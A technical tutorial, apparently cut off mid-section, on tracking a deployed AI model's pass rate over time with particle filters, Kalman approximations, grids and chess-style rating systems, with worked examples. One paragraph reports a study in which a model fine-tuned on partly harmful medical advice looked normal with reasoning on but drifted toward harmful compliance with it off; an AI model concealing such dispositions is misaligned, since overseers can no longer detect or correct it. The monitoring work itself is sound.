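# Particle filters for tracking the reliability of a deployed AI model

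## What is tracked, and the model a filter assumes

A particle filter is a statistical method for estimating a hidden quantity that changes over time, using noisy observations that arrive one after another. It keeps many weighted guesses about the quantity and updates the weights with each new observation. Engineers use particle filters to locate aircraft and robots from imperfect sensor readings. The same method can track the reliability of a deployed AI model. Here the hidden quantity is the probability that the model passes a task, and the observations are graded outcomes, usually a pass or a fail.

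A deployed model's reliability needs tracking because the model changes after deployment. Providers update models without changing their names, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, and businesses fine-tune them (train them further on specialised material) for narrow jobs. Either change can alter behaviour on tasks it was not meant to affect.

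### Fifty graded tasks a day

Suppose an operator gives a model 50 tasks every day and grades each one pass or fail. On Monday the model passes 40. The observed pass rate is 80%, and the usual 95% interval around it is

$$0.80 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{50}} = 0.80 \pm 0.11,$$

which leaves anything from 69% to 91% open. If the model passes only 35 on Tuesday, the operator has learned very little, because two days of an unchanged model at 80% differ by five or more passes about a quarter of the time.

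Pooling more days narrows the interval but can hide a change in reliability. Thirty days give 1,500 outcomes and an interval of about two points either way. Suppose reliability stood at 80% for 25 days and then fell to 60% for the last five. The pooled rate would be about 76.7%, with an interval from about 74.5% to 78.8%, which contains neither the old reliability nor the new one. The last five days alone would give roughly 60%, plus or minus six points, but the operator would have to know when the fall happened to pick them out. With a filter, the operator assumes how fast reliability changes instead of choosing a window.

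MarginLab, an independent monitoring project, works at this scale. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a news report on the project, it ran 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems, through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It treated each task as a toss of a weighted coin. By its published thresholds, a change in pass rate is significant at the 5% level if it reaches about 13.8 points for one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 for a week's 350 or 2.3 for four weeks' 1,400. The daily threshold is about the half-width of a single day's 95% confidence interval at a pass rate near 50%. A difference between two single days would have to be about 1.4 times as large to be significant, because both days' pass rates are noisy.

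MarginLab started the tracker after Anthropic reported in September 2025 that faults had degraded Claude. MarginLab's policy, as quoted by qwesr123 in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, was to always use the latest release of Claude Code. The pass rate therefore measures the agent software and the model together, as users experience them, and a drop could come from either.

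### Reliability and capability

Reliability here means the probability that the deployed model passes a task drawn from a stated set of tasks at a stated time. It depends heavily on the set. For example, NinjaHawk, the developer of another daily tracker called LiveNerf, screened 2,336 questions by putting each to Claude Opus 5.5 four times (*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, 2026). The model got about 93% right on the first attempt, and roughly 97% of the questions were either always right or always wrong. Such questions are of little use for detecting small changes, so NinjaHawk kept a panel of 78 that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The same model scored 58.4% on that panel. Both figures are correct, but each applies only to the set of questions it was measured on.

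Capability, by contrast, is what the model could do if someone prompted and configured it well. The best-known dispute over the difference dates from 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou) compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. In the revised version of the study, the models were asked whether each of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime and half composite, was prime. GPT-4 fell from 84.0% correct to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Sampling noise cannot account for changes that large on 1,000 questions.

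The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the models' behaviour had changed, but that nothing in the first version of the study suggested a loss of capability. That version had tested only primes. When they added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June GPT-4 almost always guessed "composite", so testing only primes made the change look like a collapse in accuracy.

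The revised study corrected the imbalance and still found a large fall, so the objection does not refute the result, but a weaker form of it still holds. Chen and colleagues drew their composites from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even and therefore easy to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30, and on their harder set all the versions did about equally badly. Some of the March model's 84% probably came from easy composites. Much of the rest came from writing out steps. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June. Without that request, the March version scored only 59.6%. A model that has stopped writing out its steps on one prompt may still be able to solve the same problem when prompted differently.

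A customer whose software relied on the March behaviour still lost the passes, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that the effect on users can be very similar. A filter that receives only outcomes tracks reliability and cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

A model can also change while its outcomes stay steady. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested whether it would seek extra resources or comply with harmful requests. When step-by-step reasoning was on, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a version trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. But its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share rose when reasoning was off. The statement of what is tracked should therefore specify the model's settings as well as the tasks.

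### The state-space model

To combine data from different days, a filter must assume a transition model, which describes how the hidden quantity changes over time, and an observation model, which describes how that quantity produces outcomes. Together they make a state-space model.

A probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, which makes it awkward to move about at random. The standard remedy is to let the latent state $x_t$ on day $t$ be the logit of reliability $r_t$:

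$$x_t = \log\frac{r_t}{1-r_t}, \qquad r_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_t}}.$$

The simplest transition model is then a random walk, in which each day's state is the previous day's plus a normally distributed step:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The observation model for the number of passes $y_t$ among 50 tasks is binomial:

$$y_t \mid x_t \sim \text{Binomial}(50, r_t).$$

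A starting distribution for $x_0$, expressing what the operator thinks before the first day, completes the model.

The drift rate $\sigma$ controls how far reliability is likely to move over time. With an illustrative $\sigma = 0.1$, a typical daily step is about 1.6 percentage points at a reliability of 80% and about 0.2 at 98%, because the same step on the logit scale changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. Over 30 days the steps accumulate to a standard deviation of about 0.55 on the logit scale. For a model that began at 80%, one standard deviation either side spans roughly 70% to 87%. An overnight fall from 80% to 60% is a step of −0.98, or nearly ten daily standard deviations. The drift model gives such a fall almost no probability, which is a weakness because providers replace models in a single release.

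The binomial is exact when the operator draws 50 tasks at random from the stated set each day and the attempts do not influence one another. If the operator instead uses a fixed panel of tasks that differ in difficulty, the daily count varies less than the binomial implies. In the extreme case, where 40 tasks always pass and 10 always fail, the count is 40 every day, and a filter that assumes the binomial will overstate the uncertainty about that panel.

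Two separate assumptions lie underneath. The Markov assumption is that, given the present state, the next state does not depend on earlier ones:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{0:t-1}, y_{1:t-1}) = p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_{0:t-1}$ means all the states up to day $t-1$ and $y_{1:t-1}$ all the outcomes. Written this way, the formula also excludes any influence of past outcomes on the next state, so it fails if a provider changes the model because it has been failing. It fails too if declines have momentum, so that a bad week makes a worse one likely. Momentum has a known cure, which is to put the trend into the state. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) takes this route in a proposed monitor for AI agents, whose state holds both a level of degradation and a rate.

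The other assumption is the conditional independence of outcomes. Given the present state, today's outcomes do not depend on earlier states or outcomes:

$$p(y_t \mid x_{0:t}, y_{1:t-1}) = p(y_t \mid x_t).$$

Either assumption can hold while the other fails. For example, reliability might follow a random walk exactly while the same task is marked as failed every morning because of an error in the answer key. Yesterday's failure on that task would then predict today's, even for someone who knew the true reliability.

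### Predicting and updating

Each evening, the operator wants the filtering distribution $p(x_t \mid y_{1:t})$, the probability distribution of the current state given all outcomes so far. The two assumptions let the operator compute it from only the previous evening's distribution and that day's count.

The calculation begins before the day's results arrive. Reliability may have moved overnight, so the operator takes every possible value of yesterday's state, asks where the transition model could carry it, and averages over yesterday's distribution:

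$$p(x_t \mid y_{1:t-1}) = \int p(x_t \mid x_{t-1})\, p(x_{t-1} \mid y_{1:t-1})\, dx_{t-1}.$$

This is the prediction. For a random walk, it has the same centre as yesterday's distribution and a wider spread. Because of the Markov assumption, $p(x_t \mid x_{t-1})$ in the integral doesn't need to condition on days before $t-1$.

Then the count arrives, and Bayes' rule multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the probability of the count under that state:

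$$p(x_t \mid y_{1:t}) = \frac{p(y_t \mid x_t)\, p(x_t \mid y_{1:t-1})}{\int p(y_t \mid x)\, p(x \mid y_{1:t-1})\, dx}.$$

This is the update, and it relies on the conditional independence of outcomes, since $p(y_t \mid x_t)$ does not depend on past states or counts. The denominator is the probability of today's count under the model, given the earlier counts, and it makes the result add up to one. The next day's cycle starts from this distribution.

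In a few special cases the integrals come out as tidy formulas. If both rules are linear with normally distributed noise, every distribution in the cycle stays normal, and a mean and a variance describe it completely. That case is the Kalman filter, published in 1960. If reliability never moved, a beta distribution (a standard family of curves on the range 0 to 1) would serve equally well, because updating a beta on a binomial count gives another beta. The drifting pass rate falls between the two. Seen as a function of the state, the binomial probability is proportional to

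$$\frac{e^{x_t y_t}}{(1+e^{x_t})^{50}},$$

and multiplying a normal curve by this expression does not give a normal curve. A normal step on the logit scale, for its part, does not turn a beta into a beta. The denominator has no closed form, and each further day adds another layer to the expression inside it. Ross (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes*, gives this same binomial-logit model as a case where analytic filtering is unavailable.

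*Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) approximates an observed success rate on the logit scale as a normal measurement with variance $1/[k r(1-r)]$, where $k$ is the number of attempts, and plugs in the current estimate for the unknown success rate $r$. For 50 tasks at 80%, that variance is 0.125. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a Kalman filter using this approximation settles to a 95% interval of about 74% to 85%, roughly half the width of the interval from a single day's results, and gives each new day about a quarter of the weight in its estimate. The benefit depends on $\sigma$ being about right. The approximation also gets worse near 0% and 100%. On a day when all 50 tasks pass, the observed logit is infinite and the formula must be adjusted.

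If there is only one hidden number, an operator can also evaluate the integrals on a fine grid of values. A thousand grid points require about a million multiplications a day, which is a trivial load. But at the same fineness, two hidden quantities need a million points and three need a billion, so the grid soon becomes impractical for an operator who wants to track several kinds of task or estimate the drift rate at the same time.

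Neil Gordon, David Salmond and Adrian Smith introduced the particle filter in 1993, as the "bootstrap filter", for models with nonlinear rules and non-normal noise. They replaced the integrals with a set of sampled states, moving each state at random according to the transition model and weighting it by the observation model. *Language-Aided State Estimation* (2025), which feeds reports in ordinary language into a filter, still starts from their procedure.

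### Borrowed evidence

The case for running a particle filter on a deployed model's passes and failures comes mostly from work in other settings. Among studies of AI models, *Kalman Meets Curriculum* comes closest. It models the logit of each prompt's success rate as a random walk, but it uses a Kalman filter, and its purpose is to choose the next prompts during training. Studies of deployed models have mostly compared snapshots. Kaplan reviews several, including the one by Chen and colleagues, and finds that none reports how small a change it could have detected.

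LiveNerf reports noise of about 6.6 points for each ten-day window. After its 58.4% baseline, the next two windows were 59.2% and 57.1%, well within that noise. NinjaHawk also swapped in the older Claude Opus 5 and could not reliably tell the two models apart on accuracy. Setting the model's reasoning effort to low reduced accuracy by 8.3 points, with a standard error of 4.5, and output length by 62%. Passes and failures carry limited information, and no filter can extract more than they contain. An operator who suspects a cut in effort would benefit from adding output length to the observation model.

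The closest match to the full method comes from process control, the branch of statistics used to detect faults in factories. Ross uses a particle filter to track a drifting proportion of defective items and estimate the probability that it is still within tolerance. Ross is concerned with processes that cannot simply be halted on a warning, such as hospitals, and a widely used AI service often cannot be either. A second precedent is Mark Glickman's 1995 Glicko system for rating chess players. It models each player's strength as a hidden quantity that drifts between rating periods, uses a logistic rule for the chance of winning, and updates the strength estimate with a normal approximation.

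The arithmetic carries over from these fields unchanged, but the transition model is harder to borrow. Machine parts wear and chess players improve gradually, whereas a served model can stay the same for weeks and then change in an afternoon. Ross's formulation allows abrupt jumps, but factory data cannot establish how often an AI provider will cause one or how large it will be.

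## The weight update, step by step

For pass counts, Bayes' rule leaves an integral with no closed form, and a particle filter replaces it with a sum. Each particle is one guessed value of the latent state and has a weight, and the weights add up to one. The operator estimates reliability by taking the weighted average of the particles' reliabilities, and estimates the probability that reliability is above 75% by adding up the weights of the particles whose reliability is above 75%. The filter also needs a rule for changing the weights when a new day's results arrive.

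### Importance sampling

The rule comes from importance sampling, a method for averaging over a distribution $p$ that is hard to draw from. The operator draws $N$ values from an easier distribution $q$, the proposal, and corrects for the difference with weights. For any quantity $g$ that depends on the state,

$$\text{average of } g \text{ over } p \;\approx\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w^{(i)} g(x^{(i)}), \qquad w^{(i)} \propto \frac{p(x^{(i)})}{q(x^{(i)})}.$$

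A value that turns up twice as often under $q$ as it would under $p$ gets half the weight. The proposal $q$ must be able to produce every value that has nonzero probability under $p$. The weights only need to be right up to a common factor, because the operator divides them by their total at the end.

In a filter, the target is the distribution of the whole history of states given the outcomes. Vieira and Wilkinson (2016), in *Online state and parameter estimation in Dynamic Generalised Linear Models*, derive the weights by splitting both distributions into yesterday's part and today's. The target splits as

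$$p(x_{0:t} \mid y_{1:t}) = p(x_{0:t-1} \mid y_{1:t-1}) \, \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{t-1})\, p(y_t \mid x_t)}{p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1})}.$$

This step uses both assumptions of the state-space model. The Markov assumption reduces the transition density to $p(x_t \mid x_{t-1})$, and the conditional independence of outcomes reduces the likelihood to $p(y_t \mid x_t)$. The proposal splits too, if the operator leaves each particle's past alone and draws only its new state:

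$$q(x_{0:t} \mid y_{1:t}) = q(x_{0:t-1} \mid y_{1:t-1})\, q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, y_t).$$

Now divide the first expression by the second. The ratio of the two leading factors is yesterday's weight. The denominator $p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1})$ is the same for every particle, so it drops out. What is left is the recursive update:

$$w_t^{(i)} \propto w_{t-1}^{(i)} \, \frac{p(y_t \mid x_t^{(i)})\; p(x_t^{(i)} \mid x_{t-1}^{(i)})}{q(x_t^{(i)} \mid x_{t-1}^{(i)}, y_t)}.$$

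The new weight is the old weight times the likelihood times the transition density, divided by the proposal density. The operator needs only yesterday's particles and weights to compute it.

### The bootstrap filter

The simplest proposal is the transition model itself. Each particle takes a random step, and the day's results play no part in where it goes. The transition density and the proposal density are then equal and cancel:

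$$w_t^{(i)} \propto w_{t-1}^{(i)}\, p(y_t \mid x_t^{(i)}).$$

This is the bootstrap filter, which Gordon, Salmond and Smith described in *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation*. In *The Bootstrap (Particle) Filter*, Johansen (2023) credits Stewart and McCarty with essentially the same idea in 1992, though they did not spell out the algorithm. Johansen counts 46 citations for Stewart and McCarty's paper and 11,029 for Gordon, Salmond and Smith's.

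Because of this cancellation, the operator has to simulate the transition but never has to evaluate its density, as *MCMC for State Space models* (2025) points out. A simulation of how a provider rolls out releases could serve as the transition model even if nobody could write down a formula for its density.

This proposal moves the particles without regard to the day's results, and Vieira and Wilkinson call it typically far from optimal. According to *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (Fearnhead and Künsch, 2017), the best proposal draws from $p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, y_t)$, which takes the new result into account but is rarely available exactly. Substituting it into the general formula gives a weight of $w_{t-1}^{(i)}\, p(y_t \mid x_{t-1}^{(i)})$, which does not depend on where the particle lands.

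The bootstrap filter wastes more particles when each day's results are more informative. With 50 tasks a day, reliability near 80% and a drift rate of 0.1, the predicted state has a standard deviation of about 0.20 on the logit scale once the filter has settled. The likelihood is wider, at about 0.35, so most particles land where the day's count is reasonably probable. With 5,000 tasks a day, the likelihood would narrow to about 0.035, a third of the predicted spread at that volume, and most of the particles would be wasted.

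No proposal can correct for a wrong transition model. Suppose the AI model's reliability was 80% yesterday and it passes 30 of 50 tasks today. The operator widens the proposal's steps from 0.1 to 0.5 so that some particles land near 60%, where a score of 30 out of 50 is nearly 190 times as probable as at 80%. But the transition model assigns almost no density to a step that large. If the particles start with equal weights, one that moves to 60% ends up with about $2 \times 10^{-18}$ of the weight of one that stays at 80%.

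### The procedure, with log weights

For the random walk and the binomial counts, the whole procedure is short.

1. Draw $N$ starting states from the distribution of $x_0$ and give each one the weight $1/N$.
2. Each day, move every particle by its own random step drawn from $N(0, \sigma^2)$.
3. Convert each state to a reliability $r^{(i)}$ and compute the logarithm of the probability of the day's count: $\log\binom{50}{y_t} + y_t \log r^{(i)} + (50 - y_t)\log(1 - r^{(i)})$.
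4. Add this to the logarithm of the particle's old weight, giving $a^{(i)}$.
5. Find the largest of these sums, $m$. Compute $u^{(i)} = e^{a^{(i)} - m}$ for every particle, and the total $S$ of the $u^{(i)}$.
6. Set the new weights to $u^{(i)}/S$.
7. Record $m + \log S$, the logarithm of the estimated probability of the day's count.
8. Compute the mean reliability and any other summary from the new weights.
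9. If a few particles hold nearly all the weight, resample. Then return to step 2 the next day.

The update uses logarithms because multiplying many factors below one soon produces numbers so small that computers round them to zero. *Sequential Monte Carlo samplers for semilinear inverse problems and application to magnetoencephalography* (2014) uses them for the same reason. If a model passes exactly 80% of 1,500 graded tasks, the joint probability of those individual outcomes at 80% reliability is about $10^{-326}$, below the smallest positive number that double-precision arithmetic can hold. Every weight would become zero, and the division in step 6 would fail. Subtracting the largest logarithm before exponentiating sets the heaviest particle's $u^{(i)}$ to exactly one, and the common factor cancels in the division, as *Getting Started with Particle Metropolis-Hastings for Inference in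 Nonlinear Dynamical Models* (2015) shows.

### Four particles and one day's count

A useful filter has hundreds or thousands of particles, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that after the overnight step the four particles have reliabilities of 0.40, 0.48, 0.56 and 0.64, each with weight 0.25. The deployed model then passes 20 of its 50 tasks.

| Reliability | Old weight | Probability of 20 passes in 50 | Old weight × probability | New weight |
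|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.11456 | 0.02864 | 0.624 |
| 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.06001 | 0.01500 | 0.327 |
| 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.00872 | 0.00218 | 0.048 |
| 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.00031 | 0.00008 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.0459, and dividing each one by that total gives the new weights. The mean reliability was 0.52 before the count arrived. It is now

$$0.624 \times 0.40 + 0.327 \times 0.48 + 0.048 \times 0.56 + 0.002 \times 0.64 \approx 0.434.$$

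The update raises the estimated probability that reliability is below one half from 0.50 to 0.95. It changes the particles' weights but leaves their positions the same.

The log version gives the same answer. The logarithms of the four probabilities are −2.167, −2.813, −4.742 and −8.091. Subtracting the largest leaves 0, −0.647, −2.575 and −5.925, whose exponentials are 1, 0.524, 0.076 and 0.003. Dividing each exponential by their total of 1.603 gives the weights in the table.

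The total of 0.0459 is the average of the four likelihoods, weighted by the particles' old weights. It estimates $p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1})$, the probability of the day's count given the earlier counts. If the deployed model had passed 40 tasks instead of 20, the average would have been 0.0017. About 97% of the weight would then have gone to the particle at 0.64, even though 0.64 is a poor fit for 40 passes in 50. The low average would show that none of the particles fits well, which the weights don't show because they only compare the particles with one another.

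Multiplying the daily estimates together gives an unbiased estimate of the probability of the entire record. This means that if the operator ran the filter many times on the same data with fresh random numbers, the products would average out to the exact value. Fearnhead and Künsch note that each day's estimate alone is generally biased. The operator can use the product to compare assumed drift rates.

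### Tasks of known difficulty

The binomial likelihood treats every task as a draw from the same set. If the operator knows how hard each task is, the likelihood can use that. The usual form is the Rasch model from educational testing, which *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) applies to language models. The latent state $x_t$ becomes an ability, task $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ on the same logit scale, and the pass probability is the inverse logit of the difference:

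$$p_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_t - b_j)}}.$$

The likelihood of the day's results is the product of $p_j$ over the tasks passed and $1 - p_j$ over the tasks failed. Seen as a function of ability, it is proportional to

$$\frac{e^{x_t \sum_j y_j}}{\prod_j \left(1 + e^{x_t - b_j}\right)},$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The outcomes enter only through the number of passes. Two days with the same tasks and the same total lead to the same estimate, whichever tasks the model passed. The difficulties of the tasks it was set matter a great deal, however.

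If the four particles' reliabilities now refer to tasks of difficulty zero, and all 50 of the day's tasks have difficulty 0.5, the particle at 0.56 implies a pass probability of about 0.44 on these harder tasks. After 20 passes the weights become about 0.11, 0.38, 0.40 and 0.11, and the mean is 0.521, almost the same as before the update. The count that looked like poor performance on ordinary tasks is about what one would expect on harder ones. If the filter used the plain binomial, an operator whose mix of tasks varies from day to day would mistake changes in difficulty for drift.

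The task-by-task likelihood also corrects the binomial model, which overstates the noise in a fixed panel. Given the ability, the variance of the pass count is the sum of $p_j(1-p_j)$ over the tasks, and tasks that the model nearly always passes or fails add little to it. The same sum measures how informative the count is about ability. A task passed 97% of the time contributes 0.029, and a task passed half the time contributes 0.25, nearly nine times as much. This explains NinjaHawk's choice of 78 questions that the model sometimes gets wrong. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* likewise retains items that its target model passes about half the time. Reliability on a mixed set is the average of the $p_j$ over the set, which generally differs from the pass probability on a task of average difficulty.

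Richer versions change only step 3 of the procedure. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits three models to language-model benchmarks, the simplest of which is the Rasch model. The second multiplies $x_t - b_j$ by a discrimination $a_j$, so passing a sharply discriminating task counts for more, and it now matters which tasks the AI model passed. The third adds a guessing floor $c_j$, below which the pass probability cannot fall; a natural floor for a four-option multiple-choice question is 0.25.

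Education researchers also have established methods for inferring a changing ability from right and wrong answers. In *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing*, Wang, Berger and Burdick (2013) built state-space models for repeated reading tests. The models can run retrospectively or as results arrive. The paper warns that results are often not independent given ability and difficulty, and that difficulties are often only partly known. An operator who treats estimated difficulties as exact will therefore get intervals that are too narrow.

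### A check against an exact answer

A sum over random particles only approximates the filtering distribution. To measure how closely, Ross ran a particle filter and a Kalman filter on 200 simulated sequences of 200 steps and compared their probabilities of acceptable operation. Operation was acceptable while the true value was between −0.5 and 0.5. The observations were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15, and both filters assumed a random walk with daily steps of 0.08. The Kalman filter is exact under those assumptions. The true value stayed at 0 for 50 steps, climbed to 0.9 over the next 50, held there for 40 and then returned to 0.

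| Particles | Typical error in the probability (root mean square) | 95% of errors below | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0102 | 0.0221 | 0.2178 |
| 2,000 | 0.0049 | 0.0109 | 0.1213 |
| 5,000 | 0.0032 | 0.0070 | 0.0687 |

The typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, as theory predicts. Ten times as many particles reduced it by a factor of about 3.2. Typical errors of a percentage point or less are negligible compared with the uncertainty in 50 graded tasks. But with 500 particles, the probability was wrong by almost 22 points at the worst moment in 40,000 (last column). An operator who acts on that probability has good reason to use thousands of particles, which take very little compute at one update a day.

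The comparison tests only the computation. Both filters wrongly assumed a random walk when the true path was a fixed ramp, so their agreement is not evidence for the random walk. The observations were also normally distributed, unlike pass counts. Ross then runs a particle filter on binomial counts of defective items, but without an exact filter to compare it with. With only one hidden quantity, a fine grid could provide that benchmark.

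### Kalman approximations and rating systems

The Kalman approximation that starts from the observed pass rate needs a special adjustment on days when every task passes. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which is about predicting students' answers, uses a version without that defect. It evaluates everything at the current estimate, not at the observed rate. If the predicted state is $\hat{x}$ and the pass probabilities it implies are $p_j$, the day's results act like one normal measurement

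$$z = \hat{x} + \frac{\sum_j (y_j - p_j)}{W}, \qquad \text{with variance } \frac{1}{W}, \qquad W = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j).$$

Combining this with a prediction whose variance is $V$ gives the new estimate and its variance:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + v \sum_j (y_j - p_j), \qquad \frac{1}{v} = \frac{1}{V} + W.$$

The estimate moves in proportion to the surplus of passes over the number expected. For a settled filter at 80% with $\sigma = 0.1$, $v$ is about 0.031. If all 50 tasks pass in a day, the surplus is 10, so the state rises by 0.31 and the estimated reliability rises to about 84.5%. The exact update agrees to within about 0.1 percentage points.

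The approximation is weak near 0% and 100%. *Dynamic stochastic blockmodels for time-evolving social networks* (2014) repeats a rough textbook rule that a normal curve approximates a binomial count reasonably well when $np(1-p)$ exceeds 5. With 50 tasks a day, reliabilities between about 11% and 89% meet this condition. A reliability of 98% would need more than 250 tasks a day. Even at 98% with 50 tasks, the error is modest on most days and grows as the day's result gets further from what the filter predicted. If 30 of 50 tasks pass when a settled filter is at 98%, the approximation puts reliability at 88.7%, while the most probable value under the exact update is 90.6%.

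The same formula explains the rating systems used in chess. After each game, the Elo system adjusts a player's rating by a fixed multiple $\gamma$ of the difference between the result and its expected value. If the deployed model is the player and each task is an opponent of fixed strength, this becomes

$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + \gamma\,(y_j - p_j),$$

which is the Kalman update with the variance $v$ frozen at a constant. Szczecinski and Tihon (2021), in *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating*, show that Elo, Glicko and Microsoft's TrueSkill are all instances of one approximate Kalman filter. Glicko keeps track of the variance and can let it grow between rating periods.

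Choosing $\gamma$ therefore means choosing a drift rate. A value of 0.031 makes Elo behave like the settled filter above. That is about 5.3 points per result on the chess scale. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) gives 10, 20 or 40 as the values used in chess, and any of these would make the estimate move more after each result. Because $\gamma$ is constant, Elo also cannot make larger updates when the estimate is uncertain, whether in the first week or after a gap in testing.

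Elo is also awkward for batches of graded tasks because the final rating can depend on the order of the results, as *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes. If the estimate starts at 80% with $\gamma = 0.031$ and is updated on 40 passes and 10 failures one at a time, it ends near 79.6% if the passes come first and near 80.4% if the failures do. The difference is small, but it is an artefact, since 50 tasks run on the same day have no meaningful order. The particle filter multiplies all the likelihoods together, so the order doesn't affect its estimate.

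*DataTrace* (2026) applies the rating approach to AI agents. It uses Glicko-2, a later version of Glicko, to rate agents against a frozen pool of tasks. Every agent and task starts at 1500, which initially treats the tasks as equally hard, so using known task difficulties would be a natural addition. The ratings are comparable across models only if the tasks, tools, prompt, budget and starting rating are the same.

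Duffield and colleagues compared these methods on real sports results. They fitted each method to three years of matches and scored its predictions on the following year. The score is the average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Predicting even odds for a two-way result gives a score of 0.693.

| Method | Tennis | Football | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo (with an extension for draws in football and chess) | 0.636 | 0.973 | 1.001 |
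| Glicko | 0.636 | – | – |
| Extended Kalman filter | 0.635 | 0.965 | 0.972 |
| TrueSkill2 | 0.668 | 0.961 | 0.978 |
| Particle filter | 0.639 | 0.962 | 0.974 |
| Grid of fixed skill levels | 0.636 | 0.961 | 0.976 |

Duffield and colleagues conclude that explicit state-space models clearly outperform Elo and Glicko. Their results support this for football and chess, where draws are common, but not for tennis. Tennis has only wins and losses, so it is the closest analogue to passes and failures, and there Elo ties with the grid and slightly beats the particle filter. TrueSkill2 is the outlier, and they suspect trouble in fitting its parameters. A better observation model helped more than a better algorithm. When they modelled the number of goals in football instead of only the result, the scores for predicting the result improved to between 0.950 and 0.954. For a deployed model, this suggests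 looking for richer data before replacing a working Kalman filter.

### When a grid is enough

Exact filtering is possible in the Kalman filter's case and also when the state can take only finitely many values (Doucet, Godsill and Andrieu, 2000). A grid puts the reliability problem in this second form. The operator fixes a list of possible states and stores a probability for each. Overnight, the operator spreads the probabilities to neighbouring states, then multiplies them by the likelihood when the count arrives. The grid points are fixed, so every value remains in the calculation however improbable it becomes.

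An operator who tracks one pass rate with a known drift rate doesn't need particles, because a grid is hard to improve on for a single hidden quantity. Logits from −6 to 6 in steps of 0.02 cover reliabilities from 0.25% to 99.75% with 601 points. With $\sigma = 0.1$, almost all of each point's probability stays within 25 grid points on either side, so the overnight step takes about 31,000 multiplications. A filter with 5,000 particles takes comparable work, since it needs 5,000 random draws and 5,000 likelihoods, but its answer varies from run to run, while the grid's does not. *Efficient Spectral Differentiation in Grid-Based Continuous State Estimation* (2024) gives this repeatability as one reason to prefer a grid. Unlike a single normal curve, a grid can also represent a distribution with two peaks, which arises when a bad day could be either chance or the first sign of a faulty release.

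A grid becomes impractical when the state has several parts, because each added part multiplies the number of grid points. If the operator wants to track coding ability, writing ability, an unknown drift rate and the grader's error rate, a grid with 601 points per axis would need about 130 billion points. A Kalman filter can track the two abilities with little computation, but it can't include the unknown drift rate in its state, because that rate sets the size of a random step and the filter assumes a linear model with normal noise. In a particle filter, each particle becomes a list of four numbers, and its new weight is still its old weight times the likelihood.

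Extra dimensions can still make a particle filter much less accurate. Vieira and Wilkinson state that the error falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$ whatever the dimension, but the error at a given $N$ can grow very fast as dimensions are added. Fearnhead and Künsch describe results in which the largest weight approaches one as the dimension of the observations increases, unless the number of particles grows exponentially. A filter that tracks four hidden quantities from a modest batch of daily results is far from that regime, but one that tracks a separate ability for each of a hundred task types could be well inside it.

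A particle filter can handle more dimensions when part of the state would be linear and normal if the rest were known. The particles then carry only the rest, and each runs its own small Kalman filter for the linear part. Fearnhead and Künsch describe this method as Rao–Blackwellisation. In the four-part example, each particle would hold a drift rate and a grader error rate, with an approximate Kalman filter for the two abilities, so the random sampling would cover two dimensions instead of four.

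## Weight degeneracy and resampling

A particle filter becomes useless within weeks without its last step, resampling. Each daily update multiplies a particle's weight by the probability of that day's count, so small differences between particles compound. Suppose the deployed model's reliability stays at 80%, and one particle stays at 80% while another stays at 75%. A typical day's 50 outcomes increase the first particle's weight relative to the second's by a factor of about 1.4, which is weak evidence, but thirty such days increase it by a factor of about 36,000.

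In a real filter, the particles also move every night. A particle's weight reflects how well its whole history has fitted the outcomes, but the operator wants to know the current reliability. A particle that was far off in the first week keeps its tiny weight even after it wanders to the right value, and one that fitted well for weeks can still dominate for a while after it drifts away. According to *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019), the largest weight quickly approaches one, so a single particle ends up representing the whole distribution. This problem, called weight degeneracy, reduces the filter's output to one value with almost no spread, which an operator could mistake for certainty.

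Adding particles is a poor remedy. The relative variance of an average of $N$ weights depends on the ratio between the mean squared weight and the square of the mean weight. If the days contribute independent factors, the daily ratios multiply. With a ratio of only 1.05 a day, the relative variance after $t$ days is

$$\frac{1.05^t - 1}{N}.$$

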